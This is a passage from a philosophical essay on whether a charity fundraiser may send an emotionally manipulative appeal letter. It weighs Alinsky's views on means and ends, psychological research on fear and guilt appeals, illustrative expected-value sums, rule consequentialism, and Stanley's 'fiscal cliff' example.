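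The first premise is most appealing from the children's point of view. A child who goes untreated because the fundraiser chose the plain letter dies, and she had no say in that choice, while a reader who gets the manipulative one loses some money and is upset for an evening. If people had to choose between the letters without knowing whether they would be the reader or the child, most would probably choose the one that raised more money.

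The premise also implies that if an honest letter and a manipulative one would have exactly the same effects, and being manipulated is not bad in itself, the fundraiser has no reason to prefer the honest one. Most people would say that she should send the honest one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any philosophers claim that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because most people think it can be wrong even when it helps. An act consequentialist can reply that real letters never have exactly the same effects, and that our dislike of manipulation comes from cases where it does harm. Even if that explains the dislike, it doesn't show that the dislike is mistaken.

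### The sums for the letter

Suppose the fundraiser is about to send her appeal to a shorter list (all figures here are invented). The plain version would bring in 100 gifts of £50, or £5,000, and the manipulative letter would bring in 160 such gifts, or £8,000. She also expects the manipulative letter to give 500 people a bad evening, and she values the harm of each bad evening at £1.

| | Plain version | Manipulative letter |
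|---|---|---|
| Gifts of £50 | 100 | 160 |
| Money raised | £5,000 | £8,000 |
| Cost of distress | £0 | £500 |
| Total | £5,000 | £7,500 |

On these figures, the manipulative letter comes out £2,500 ahead. An act consequentialist who could choose only between these two letters, and expected no other effects, would have to say that she should post the manipulative one.

The result depends heavily on the price assigned to a bad evening. At £6 per evening, the two letters would be equally good, and at £10 the plain version would be better by £2,000. Many people would pay more than £1 to avoid an evening of guilt about a dead child.

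But pounds are a poor measure of what is at stake. The donors lose the extra £3,000 that the charity receives, so the gain is the difference between what the money does for the children and what it would have done for the donors. If £50 pays for one child's treatment, the extra money is enough to treat sixty more children, and if one in ten of them would otherwise have died, it saves six lives. Even valued at £10 an evening, the readers' distress looks small beside that. But if the donors give £50 less to another charity that does as much good, the letter causes distress without making the children as a whole better off.

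The table also leaves out other letters she could send. Suppose she wrote a third version, just as honest as the plain one, in which she named the clinic that would receive the money. If it brought in 155 gifts and caused no distress, its total would be £7,750. The manipulative letter would still raise the most money, but it would no longer have the best outcome. A fundraiser who relies on this argument therefore has to look hard for honest alternatives before she can say the second premise is true.

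### Alinsky on means and ends

Alinsky (1971), in *Rules for Radicals*, has much less patience with such scruples. He was an American community organiser who spent his career helping poor neighbourhoods fight companies and city governments, and he devoted a chapter, "Of Means and Ends", to the objections he kept hearing. He says the only real question is whether "this particular end" justifies "this particular means", and that asking whether the end justifies the means in general is meaningless. He argues that people who agree with a movement's aims but never with its methods help those already in power. He thinks anyone who sacrifices the good of the many to keep a clean conscience doesn't care enough about people to be "corrupted" for them.

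He offers eleven rules about the ethics of means and ends. In brief:

1. People worry less about the ethics of means when they have a personal interest in the issue or are close to the conflict.
2. Their judgement of the means depends on their politics.
3. In war, the end justifies almost any means.
4. People should judge an action in the context of its own time.
5. The more means people have to choose from, the more they worry about ethics.
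6. The less important the end, the more one can afford to evaluate the means ethically.
7. Success or failure largely determines the ethical verdict.
8. The morality of a means depends on whether its users are close to defeat or to victory.
9. Opponents automatically judge any effective means unethical.
10. You do what you can with what you have, and clothe it in moral garments.
11. Goals must be phrased in general terms, such as "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity".

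One test of such a rule is whether it would help someone who sincerely wanted to know what to do, and most of these would not. If opponents condemn every effective tactic, an organiser can learn to ignore their complaints, but she can't conclude that her own tactic is acceptable. Successful rebels get called founding fathers because of how people write history, and the rebels couldn't have used that as a guide beforehand. The last two rules are advice on presentation, which someone with a terrible cause could follow equally well.

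Other rules sound like moral criteria, but Alinsky supports them with evidence about what people say. His example for the eighth is the atomic bomb. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima when Japan was already close to defeat, and people have argued about it ever since. He says nobody would have questioned its use if the Americans had had it just after Pearl Harbor. He may be right, but frightened people can fail to question things that are wrong. A related, reasonable principle is that drastic methods are harder to justify when they add little to the chance of success. A consequentialist would accept that principle regardless of what people said about the bomb.

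Alinsky's account of Gandhi has the same gap. He argues that Gandhi chose passive resistance because he had no guns and no people willing to use them, and then presented the choice as a moral one. He points out that the Indian National Congress outlawed passive resistance eight months after independence. Even if he is right about Gandhi's reasons, passive resistance could still have been morally better than shooting people.

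Alinsky's own moral criterion is "doing what is best for the most." During a fight with a large corporation, someone threatened to publish photographs of him and his girlfriend at a motel, and he told them to go ahead. Soon afterwards, a junior executive who secretly supported his side offered him proof that one of the opposition's leaders was gay. Alinsky refused it because he found it loathsome to drag someone's private life into the fight. But he says he would have used it without any reservations if he had been convinced that it was the only way to win, because 40,000 poor people would otherwise have lost.

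The story reveals more about Alinsky's view than the rules do. He chose not to expose the man, though it might have helped him, so he evidently thought that doing so mattered morally. Yet he says he would have done it without reservations if there had been no other way. Someone who thought there was always a moral reason against exposing the man, even when other reasons outweighed it, could have made both decisions but would still have had reservations.

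Alinsky's example closest to the fundraiser's letter is the American Declaration of Independence. It lists the injustices that the colonists blamed on Britain but none of the benefits Britain provided, such as food during famines and soldiers in wartime. Alinsky imagines an honest version that puts justice 60 per cent on the colonists' side and 40 per cent on Britain's. Nobody would leave his family and his crops to fight for a 20 per cent difference, he says, so Jefferson and the others had to write as if their side were entirely right. He concludes that the omission was justified from one point of view and deliberate deceit from the other, but it could be both justified and deceitful. Whether it was deliberate deceit depends on whether Jefferson meant to mislead people, and British and American readers could agree about that while disagreeing about whether independence was worth it.

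A harsher example is from the Boston Massacre of 1770, when British soldiers shot into a crowd. One of the victims, Patrick Carr, said on his deathbed that the townspeople had been the aggressors and the soldiers had fired in self-defence. The revolutionary Samuel Adams discredited this testimony among Protestant New Englanders by reminding them that Carr was an Irish Catholic. Alinsky grants that we may now see this as the British did, as a rotten use of bigotry, but he reminds us that we are not in the middle of a revolution. But the main problem seems to be that Adams used prejudice to stop people from weighing Carr's testimony. They needed this evidence about how badly the British had behaved to judge for themselves how good the revolutionary cause was.

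A more sympathetic reader can find a usable test in Alinsky. In *On Situational Ethics and Political Activism*, Karpf, who teaches the chapter to students of political communication, sums it up as a question for any activist: "You're doing this for that?" He applies it to the Canadian truckers who blocked a border bridge and much of central Ottawa over a vaccine requirement that 90 per cent of truckers already met. The harm to bystanders seems out of proportion to the complaint. A student group that occupied the university president's office over a small rise in activity fees would fail the test for the same reason.

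This is a real moral criterion, because it compares the harm of the method with the importance of the aim and the chance of achieving it. A universal rule can permit some disruptive protests and forbid others. "Cause serious disruption only to prevent a serious wrong" is one such rule, and the truckers broke it. Karpf thinks the criterion shows that universal ethics has little to offer in political conflicts, but his argument wrongly assumes that anyone who approves of one disruptive protest would have to approve of them all.

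Karpf's question also depends on getting the facts right. Many of the people who attacked the Capitol in January 2021 could have asked themselves whether they were "doing this for that" and answered yes, because others had misled them about the 2020 American election. Karpf says the attack would have been justified if one party really had rigged the election. He therefore wants the heaviest penalties to fall on those who knowingly spread the lie, rather than on those who acted on it.

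In the case of the letter, the answer to this question favours the fundraiser. An evening of undeserved guilt seems a small harm if it saves a child's life, and Alinsky would have told her to post the letter and stop worrying about her conscience. But her readers could answer that their complaint was about what she did to them, not about her conscience.

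## Does emotional manipulation deliver the results claimed for it?

The fundraiser expects her manipulative letter to raise £20,000 more than the plain one, and the consequentialist case for posting it depends on that guess. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on messages that frighten people, make them feel guilty or show them a child in need. Nearly all of these test appeals that may be honest, so their success wouldn't show that arousing unwarranted fear or guilt works.

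### Fear

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In a typical experiment, one group got a message meant to frighten them about something like tetanus or drunk driving, and another got a milder message, a neutral one or no message. The researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

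The frightening messages worked, with an average effect (d) of 0.29. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

Messages did better if they assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could manage it (0.43, against 0.21 without either assurance). In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined the two assurances separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, and found that only the assurance that the action would work made a difference. A charity can use this finding honestly by explaining that its medicine cures the disease.

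In the 2015 analysis, the result that matters most for manipulation is that high fear did no better than moderate fear (d = −0.05). The margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. Only 21 of the samples could be used for this comparison, because it required experiments with at least three levels of fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear has a maximum useful level. If guilt works the same way, the fundraiser may gain nothing by making her readers feel terrible. But her plain version aims at only slight discomfort, which may be closer to the low level of fear in these experiments than to the moderate one, in which case she could still gain by making readers more uncomfortable.

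One of the largest effects in the collection comes from a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, who tested warnings about marijuana and about a fictional drug. The marijuana warnings had almost no effect on people's intentions, but the warning about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. This was a single sample of 194 people, and it is easy to decide never to take a drug you have never heard of. Still, the result suggests that people are easier to frighten about things they know nothing about, and most of the fundraiser's readers had never heard of the disease.

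The evidence that fear appeals change behaviour is weaker. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier analysis by Peters and colleagues, who pooled eight comparisons that measured behaviour and found an effect of 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to the number of people vaccinated.

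### Guilt

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies, with 7,512 participants in total, that compared guilt appeals with neutral messages or tasks. The average effect was 0.19, on a scale very similar to d. The appeals affected how guilty people felt (0.46) more than what they did (0.16).

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that blaming the audience makes an appeal less effective. The average effect was 0.36 in the 14 studies whose appeals only described somebody's suffering, and 0.08 in the 12 whose appeals also held the audience responsible for it. The fundraiser's letter tries to make readers feel that they let the girl die, so it resembles the second group and may be less effective than a plain account of the girl's death, which would resemble the first. However, the two groups of studies also differed in other ways. When Peng and colleagues adjusted for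 several other features of the appeals, the gap remained but was only marginally significant.

There are other reasons not to rely on the average. The 22 published studies had an average effect of 0.22, while the four unpublished ones had an average of 0.01. The usual statistical checks found no sign that researchers had withheld disappointing results, but four studies is a small sample. The analysis also has no separate category for charity appeals. Guilt appeals did best in education (0.34) and on environmental subjects (0.23), and slightly worse than neutral messages in advertising (−0.11).

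Nearly all the studies of guilt measured its effect immediately. Only one measured it after more than a week, and by then it had disappeared. That should concern anyone who hopes guilt will turn people into regular donors, though perhaps not a fundraiser whose readers give the same evening. The effects of fear may last longer. In the 27 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues had results from more than two weeks later, the effects were no smaller than on the first day.

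None of this evidence measures the effect of excessive guilt, because Peng and colleagues left out studies that compared different levels of guilt. A reader who feels guilty about throwing away a plastic bottle may be feeling an appropriate amount of guilt.

### One child or many

The fundraiser's letter names the dead girl. Charities often write about a single child because people tend to give more to a particular person than to people described by statistics (the "identifiable victim effect").

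Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested this on 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania. They paid each person five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained facts about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and a short description of a little girl. Among people who got no further information, those who read the facts gave $1.17 on average and those who saw the girl gave $2.83.

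The donations were real money and the difference was large, but it may not be reproducible. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which failed. In the original experiment, whether people saw the girl or the statistics accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in giving. In the replication, the estimate was zero, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent.

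A related claim is that one identified victim attracts more money than a group. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a well-known experiment on this with 2,003 Americans and could not reproduce the result either. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and many.

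An appeal about a particular victim may move people without making them give more, so emotional response may be a poor measure of whether an appeal works. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) describes a series of experiments in which identifying a victim made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one, participants read either about a hospital's work or a letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer. Those who read the letter were more moved but less willing to donate.

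The effect may still exist in some conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims after the experimenters had put the donors in a bad mood, but not after they had put them in a good one. If that is right, a fundraiser might raise more by saddening her readers before she introduces the girl. That would be manipulative on most accounts, much like Jack worrying Jill about her job before they discuss the holidays.

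Showing one child isn't manipulative in itself, so the plain version could also include the girl's name and photograph. Small and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct amount to give. People who give more to one child than to thousands are inconsistent, but that may be because they feel too little for the thousands rather than too much for the one.

### Photographs and arguments

Emotional appeals might be worth defending if nothing else persuaded people to give. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested whether a philosophical argument could prompt donations as well as a photograph could. They recruited 1,260 American adults online and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed their quality checks. Each participant had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of it they would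 give to an effective charity for children in poor countries.

One group read an argument based on Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that we should save a drowning child in front of us, and most people agree that faraway lives matter as much. The text explained that we may feel less for distant children because humans evolved in small groups that distrusted outsiders, and concluded that we should spend less on luxuries and give some of the money away. Another group saw a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped. Two other groups got both appeals, in different orders, and a control group got neither.

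| Appeal | Average pledge from $100 |
|---|---|
| None | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Photograph | $45.51 |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 |

The argument and the photograph both raised more money than no appeal did. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but they may not work equally well. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be anything from about $3 in favour of the argument to about $10 in favour of the photograph. Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and so make significance easier to reach. With a two-tailed test, the argument's advantage over no appeal would have narrowly missed significance in their main analysis.

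People who read the argument also said they were slightly more upset than people who saw Aisha. Perhaps it persuaded them partly by making them feel something about distant children, but it gave them a reason for that feeling.

The photograph raised about 9 per cent more than the argument, whereas the fundraiser expects her manipulative letter to raise 50 per cent more than her plain one. People may give more freely from a prize they haven't won than from their own savings, so the figures don't apply directly to her appeal. But she can't assume that an honest argument would fail to persuade her readers to give. In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) compared rational, numerical and emotional prompts, and they describe the evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive.

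### When people notice

A reader who thinks a charity is trying to manipulate her may throw away its letter for that reason alone. Marketing researchers call her suspicion "inferred manipulative intent". A reader may also resist because she feels pushed, which psychologists call reactance.

Before showing participants the charity's letter, Small and her colleagues taught half of them that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The short lesson mentioned a girl in Texas who attracted over $700,000 in donations after falling into a well. People who had read it gave the girl in the photograph only $1.36, less than half of what others gave her. In response to the statistics, they gave $1.26, hardly more than people who hadn't read the lesson. So the lesson cost the charity money without making people noticeably more generous to the other children.

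The lesson contained no accusation against the charity, and Small and colleagues think it worked by making people more analytical, which weakened their sympathy. Some participants may also have felt that the photograph was a trick. The failed replication makes the result harder to rely on, because the lesson couldn't have removed the photograph's advantage if there was none to begin with.

A 1983 experiment by Fukada, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include in their analysis, comes closer to the question. He gave women different warnings before a frightening message that recommended a health check. The message's effect on their intentions was 0.99 with no warning, 0.58 when he warned them that it was meant to persuade them, and 1.08 when he warned them that it would frighten them. This suggests that people may object more to someone trying to change their minds than to being scared. However,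 the differences could easily be chance. Each of the eight combinations of warnings had only 76 women, and one combination that mentioned persuasion had the largest effect, at 1.10.

The evidence on guilt also gives some support to the idea that people resist pressure. Peng and colleagues describe O'Keefe's analysis of five studies, in which more explicit guilt appeals were less persuasive (a correlation of −0.26). They also report Turner and Rains's finding that guilt appeals make people angry as well as guilty. Resentment could explain why appeals that blame the audience do so badly. But people may instead reject the accusation because they disagree with it, without feeling manipulated.

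Pressure doesn't always backfire. Guilt appeals that told people how to make amends did better than those that didn't, even though a direct request might seem more coercive. Only three studies left the request out, so this is weak evidence too.

*Appeal to fear in health care* summarises 1953 work by Janis and Feshbach, who found that audiences made anxious by a fear appeal may stop paying attention, avoid thinking about the threat or turn against the person warning them. A charity that turns people against it could lose more than a single donation. But these experiments mainly measured whether people went along with a message, so they don't show how much trust a charity would lose over several years, which is the loss that worries many consequentialists.

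### What a test of manipulation would need

Whether a fundraising letter is manipulative depends partly on what its writer believes, but the same words will raise the same amount of money whoever sends them. An experiment on manipulation therefore has to compare a letter that is as emotional as its writer thinks the facts warrant with one that is more emotional.

The researchers could first ask fundraisers how guilty readers ought to feel. The fundraisers would then write two letters with the same facts and the same request, one meant to produce that much guilt and the other meant to produce more. A separate group of readers would rate how guilty each letter made them feel, to check that the letters worked as intended. The fundraisers would have to make the first, honest letter as good as they could, because a manipulative letter that outperformed a dull one wouldn't show that manipulation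 was necessary.

The researchers would then post the letters to real households, chosen at random, and count the money. They would have to follow the same households for several years to see whether they gave again, gave less to other charities or stopped trusting charity letters. They could also tell some households how the writers had chosen the amount of guilt, and see what they did next. This would measure how much being found out harms the charity, though it might also cause some of the damage the charity feared.

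The fundraiser could test the immediate effect herself. She expects 8 per cent of households to donate in response to the plain letter and 12 per cent in response to the manipulative one. If she sent each letter to about 900 households, she would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. But if every gift were £50 and the manipulative letter raised only a tenth more than the plain one, she would need about 19,000 households for each letter to have the same chance of detecting it, and her list has only 10,000.

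## Why do many consequentialists reject it in practice?

Suppose the fundraiser tested both letters and found that the manipulative one raised more money. An act consequentialist could still tell her to send the plain version if he thought the later effects of manipulation would probably do more harm than the extra money would do good. He wouldn't have to think that manipulation is wrong in itself.

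### Exposure and lost trust

Cholbi expects consequentialists to argue this way about political manipulation. Leaders who manipulate the public into supporting a just war may get a good result in the short term. But if people find out, they will trust their government less and have less reason to believe what it tells them next, even when it is true. A consequentialist might therefore conclude that no single manipulation is worth the risk of long-run damage to public discussion.

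As a possible example, Cholbi mentions the steady decline in Americans' trust in their political leaders since the Vietnam War, which he blames on past manipulation by the government and the media. He adds that he is not a political scientist. A decline over several decades could have many causes, so the example is more useful as an illustration of his argument than as evidence for it.

The fundraiser is less likely to be caught than a liar, because a journalist who checked her letter would find every sentence true. To expose her, somebody would have to know what she intended, perhaps from an email or a former colleague. But readers can lose trust even if she is never exposed. After several such letters have upset them, some will stop opening mail from charities, and nobody will tell the fundraiser why.

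### The sums with exposure included

On the fundraiser's shorter list, the manipulative letter came out £2,500 ahead of the plain one, after subtracting £500 for readers' distress. Suppose that exposure would cost the charity £20,000 in later gifts (another invented figure). If *p* is the probability of exposure, the letter's average advantage is:

£2,500 − (*p* × £20,000)

The manipulative letter and the plain version do equally well on average when the probability of exposure, *p*, is 12.5 per cent. Above that, the plain version is better. At 20 per cent, the expected cost of exposure is £4,000, so the manipulative letter does £1,500 worse on average.

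A fundraiser who faced a 20 per cent risk would still come out £2,500 ahead four times out of five. The fifth time she would end up £17,500 behind. She could easily send several of these letters, see each one succeed, and conclude that her critics were wrong.

The result also depends on how much exposure would cost. The table shows the letter's average advantage over the plain version for three possible costs:

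| Cost of exposure | 5% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | +£2,000 | +£1,500 | +£500 |
| £20,000 | +£1,500 | +£500 | −£1,500 |
| £50,000 | £0 | −£2,500 | −£7,500 |

The fundraiser can't tell which row or column applies to her. Most of the experiments on emotional appeals measured a single response, so she can't learn from them how often charities get caught or how many donors then leave. A consequentialist also has to count effects on everyone, which makes the harm harder to estimate. If a scandal at her charity cost other charities another £20,000, the letter would stop being worthwhile at a 6.25 per cent chance of exposure. But some donors who abandoned her charity would give the money to another one, and if that charity did as much good, those gifts would not be a loss.

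### Estimates by people who believe in the cause

The person who makes these estimates usually wants them to favour the manipulative letter. The fundraiser has watched children recover, she may have a target to meet, and she has already written the letter. She only has to put the chance of exposure at 10 per cent instead of 15 to turn an average loss of £500 into an average gain of £500. She could do this without being dishonest, because no evidence rules out either figure.

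Even without any bias, mistakes wouldn't cancel out. Suppose twenty fundraisers consider similar letters, and half overestimate the benefits while half underestimate them. Those who overestimate are more likely to send their letters, so the letters sent will tend to do less good than their writers expected.

In *Is altruistic deception really necessary?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user PhilGoetz asked whether people who find themselves twisting the truth to win support should take this as evidence that their cause is worth less than they think. He thought that the abolitionist movement and the 1960s civil rights movement had managed without wholesale lying because they had strong true arguments. One commenter replied that most political causes need dishonest methods because of how politics works, so needing them is little evidence of whether a cause is good.

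PhilGoetz's argument works best when the audience would benefit from what it refuses to support. If a town won't pay for its own flood wall, the residents may know something the campaigners don't. The fundraiser's readers, however, would be paying for other people's children, and they could be reluctant to give however well the medicine works. Their reluctance is therefore weak evidence against her cause. It is slightly better evidence against her belief that they deserve to feel little guilt, since a hard-liner would say they should feel guilty about that reluctance.

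### When other causes copy the method

A successful letter also encourages others to copy it. Suppose a second charity uses the fundraiser's method on the same households. If those households have only so much to give, each charity could end up raising £5,000 again, as it would have done with plain letters. Several hundred people would have had a bad evening, and the children would be no better off.

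Worse causes can also copy manipulative tactics. Honest argument gives some advantage to people who are right, because they have better evidence. But undeserved guilt and exaggerated fear work about as well for a campaign against a useful vaccine as for one in favour of it. If everyone relied on these tactics, the campaigns with the most money and the best copywriters would win.

This matters to an act consequentialist only if posting the letter would cause some of the copying. A large charity might set an example for others, but a small one probably wouldn't, and its rivals may have been using guilt for years. The fundraiser could accept that everyone would be better off if charities stopped manipulating people and still reply that her letter makes almost no difference to whether they stop.

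### Judging the rule instead of the letter

A rule consequentialist would reject that reply, just as he would reject it from a resident who throws one more bag of garbage into the river. Brad Hooker, the best-known recent defender of the view, sets out a version of it in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He asks which moral code would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation grew up accepting it. He also counts the burden of teaching a code against it, so a more complicated code has to do enough extra good to outweigh the added burden.

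A code that let people manipulate others whenever they thought it would do good looks unattractive by this test. People reading a charity's letter would have grown up with the same code, so they would know that the charity might be trying to make them feel guiltier than they should. They would learn to discount charities' appeals, including the honest ones. A code that forbade manipulation in charity letters would let readers take a moving letter more or less at face value, which helps both charities and readers.

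The usual objection is that this is "rule worship", a phrase the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made famous. If the fundraiser somehow knew that her letter would save six children and do no lasting damage, it seems strange for a consequentialist to let them die for the sake of a rule that works well in other cases. Hooker's code includes a duty to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, but six deaths may not count as a disaster.

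The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to keep the benefits of firm rules while holding that outcomes are what ultimately matter. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles such as "don't lie". According to the London Review of Books' *Moral Thinking*, a review of Hare's book of that name, these principles are for everyday life, when people must act with little time to think and imperfect knowledge of the facts. At the critical level, people reason about consequences to choose their everyday principles, and to decide what to do when those principles conflict or don't cover the situation.

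On Hare's view, the fundraiser should have a settled reluctance to manipulate people, strong enough that she doesn't weigh the consequences again every time she writes a letter. This reluctance would protect her from her own bias when she most wants to raise money. It might occasionally stop her from sending a letter that would have done more good, but Hare argues that people who trust their own calculations will make worse mistakes more often.

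One difficulty is that the fundraiser's everyday principles conflict, since one forbids her to manipulate her readers and another requires her to help children who are dying of a curable disease. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that such conflicts are much more common than Hare supposes, so people would have to use critical thinking very often. If so, the fundraiser would again have to calculate the consequences before every appeal.

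Hare's approach can still partly work despite this. Charities know in advance that honesty and fundraising will conflict, so they can do the critical thinking before anyone has a particular letter to defend. The managers could agree on a policy in a quiet month and ask someone outside the fundraising team to estimate the risks. The fundraiser would then follow the policy when she wrote her appeal.

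### Would a rule with exceptions do better?

Hare (1972) argues in *Rules of war and moral reasoning* that when rules can be as specific as we like, judging acts by rules gives the same results in practice as judging each act by its consequences. It seems that we could improve a rule against manipulation by adding exceptions for cases where it prevents a good outcome. With a perfect set of exceptions, the rule would permit every manipulative act that did the most good and forbid all the others. It would have the best results if everybody could apply it correctly, but people who could do that could judge each act by its consequences without a rule.

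In practice, an exception to a rule has to work for people who sometimes misjudge when it applies. Suppose charities adopt the rule "never manipulate readers unless it will do more good than harm", and fundraisers use the exception 100 times. In 30 cases there is no real risk of exposure, and each letter does £2,500 of good. In the other 70, the fundraisers have missed a 20 per cent chance of exposure, and each letter does £1,500 of harm on average. The letters do £75,000 of good and £105,000 of harm in total, so a complete ban would have been better by £30,000.

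With these figures, the exception does more good than a ban only if fundraisers are right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, so being right half the time would be enough. The consequentialist case for a strict rule therefore depends on how good people's judgement is, and there is little evidence about that for charity letters.

Narrower exceptions are easier to defend. A rule could allow manipulation when someone's life is in immediate danger, the target is responsible for the danger, and no honest method would work in time. Irving, the interrogator looking for the bomb, meets all three conditions, and others could check this afterwards. The fundraiser does not, because her readers didn't cause the disease and her plain letter would raise enough for most of the medicine. An exception for every case where lives are at stake would cover her, but it would also cover nearly every appeal by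 an effective medical charity, leaving little of the rule.

People who want the exceptions without losing trust might try to keep them secret, but that raises the separate question of whether a moral rule can depend on secrecy.

### The "fiscal cliff"

The philosopher Jason Stanley offers a real case in *Propaganda in Liberal Democracy*, a chapter of his book on propaganda. The United States was due to raise taxes and cut government spending sharply at the start of 2013. These measures would have greatly reduced the deficit, but they would also have taken so much money out of a weak economy that many economists feared another recession. In February 2012 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, warned Congress of a "massive fiscal cliff".

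Stanley considers Bernanke's aim laudable, since Bernanke wanted to prevent a devastating loss of jobs, but objects to how the warning worked. Both main parties regularly described deficits as terrible, and people tended to think of government borrowing like a family's debt. When they heard that the country was approaching a fiscal cliff, Stanley says, they naturally assumed that the deficit was about to soar. He cites a poll in which 47 per cent of the public thought that going over the cliff would increase the deficit and only 14 per cent knew that it would reduce it.

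Stanley then assumes, "speculatively but not unreasonably", that Bernanke knew people would misunderstand his warning and that this would make it more effective. On this assumption, Bernanke relied on a false belief when he could have corrected it. The public stayed confused, and politicians could go on using the fear of deficits against their opponents. According to Stanley, this led to the crisis of October 2013 over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on how much the government may borrow. He says the crisis cost nearly 1 per cent of national income, or about $150 billion, and destroyed an estimated 750,000 jobs, even though the misleading phrase was meant to save jobs.

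The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Stanley seems to have used an online survey that the news site Business Insider published in December 2012. Bouie (2012) reported that 12.6 per cent of answers were correct and advised readers to treat the results cautiously. *Fiscal Cliff Confusion* (Joszt, 2012) reports that another 28.1 per cent said they didn't know. Some of the rest were probably guessing. *Poll respondents tricked by Panetta-Burns plan* (Ryssdal, 2012) reports that a different poll in the same week found that a quarter of Americans recognised a deficit plan that the pollsters had made up.

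The survey also couldn't show that the phrase caused the confusion, because everyone's question included the words "fiscal cliff". To test Stanley's explanation, the pollsters would have had to ask some people about "the tax rises and spending cuts due in January" and compare the answers. Bouie instead thinks most Americans use "deficit" as a rough word for a bad economy, so they expected the deficit to rise because they expected the economy to suffer. Americans had also been confused about deficits before Bernanke's speech. McIntyre (2010), in *Americans Don't Understand The Deficit*, drew that conclusion from a poll published more than a year earlier.

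People did understand the part of the warning that mattered most to Bernanke. In a November 2012 survey by the Pew Research Center (2012) and the *Washington Post*, 62 per cent expected the tax rises and spending cuts to have a mostly negative effect on the economy. They could have believed this without any view about the deficit, so the warning may not have depended on the false belief to be effective.

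A speaker can choose a misleading metaphor without manipulating anybody, and there is little sign that Bernanke meant to mislead anyone. In testimony quoted in Popik's *Fiscal Cliff*, he explained that the cliff consisted of "large spending cuts and tax increases" and hoped that Congress could achieve "the same long-run fiscal improvement" more gradually. A careful listener could work out from this that the cliff would reduce the deficit. The metaphor was still a poor one. *How Does the Conventional Wisdom Become Conventional?* (Buchanan, 2012) called it "just plain misleading", because the economy would have declined gradually and Congress could have reversed the damage without any steep climb.

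The link between the phrase and the crisis of 2013 is weaker still. A Brookings Institution timeline by Reynolds and Wallach includes a bitter fight over the debt ceiling in the summer of 2011, months before Bernanke's speech. Republicans were already demanding a dollar of spending cuts for every dollar of new borrowing. The government also partly shut down in October 2013, mainly over President Obama's health care law. Politicians had plenty of reasons to fight that were unrelated to how voters understood the word "cliff".

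Stanley's figures also cover much more than that October. They match a study by David Stockton of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which The National Memo's *Study* summarises. Stockton estimated the combined effect of a series of crises from 2011 to 2013, including the earlier debt-ceiling fight and the threat of the fiscal cliff. For the shutdown and debt-ceiling standoff of October 2013, a US government report, *Impacts and Costs of the October 2013 Federal Government Shutdown* (2013), gives an estimate of 120,000 fewer new private-sector jobs in the first twelve days. That is serious harm, but the number is less than a sixth of Stanley's.

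A full consequentialist account would also have to include benefits. In January 2013 Congress passed a deal that prevented large tax increases for most Americans and delayed and reduced the spending cuts. If the phrase deserves some blame for what happened that October, it may also deserve some credit for the deal, but nobody has measured its effect on either.

So the case is good evidence that many people misunderstood the cliff, but it does little to show that a well-meant phrase eliminated hundreds of thousands of jobs. Economists and pollsters studied these events closely, and the effect of those two words is still unclear. A fundraiser has far less evidence for predicting the long-term effects of a letter, and so does anyone who tells her that those effects will be bad.

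Bernanke had honest alternatives. According to Democracy Journal's *The Case for Oldspeak*, the journalist Ezra Klein argued for "austerity crisis", which sounds alarming and describes the problem accurately. If that phrase would have worked as well, a consequentialist had a reason to prefer it without predicting what harm the misleading one would do.

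## May a method be right if it works only while it stays secret?

Much manipulation stops working once people know about it. The fundraiser's letter would probably raise much less if it ended with "I arranged these facts to make you feel guiltier than I think you should." So anyone who defends manipulation because of the good it does may also have to defend keeping it secret.

### Sidgwick's argument

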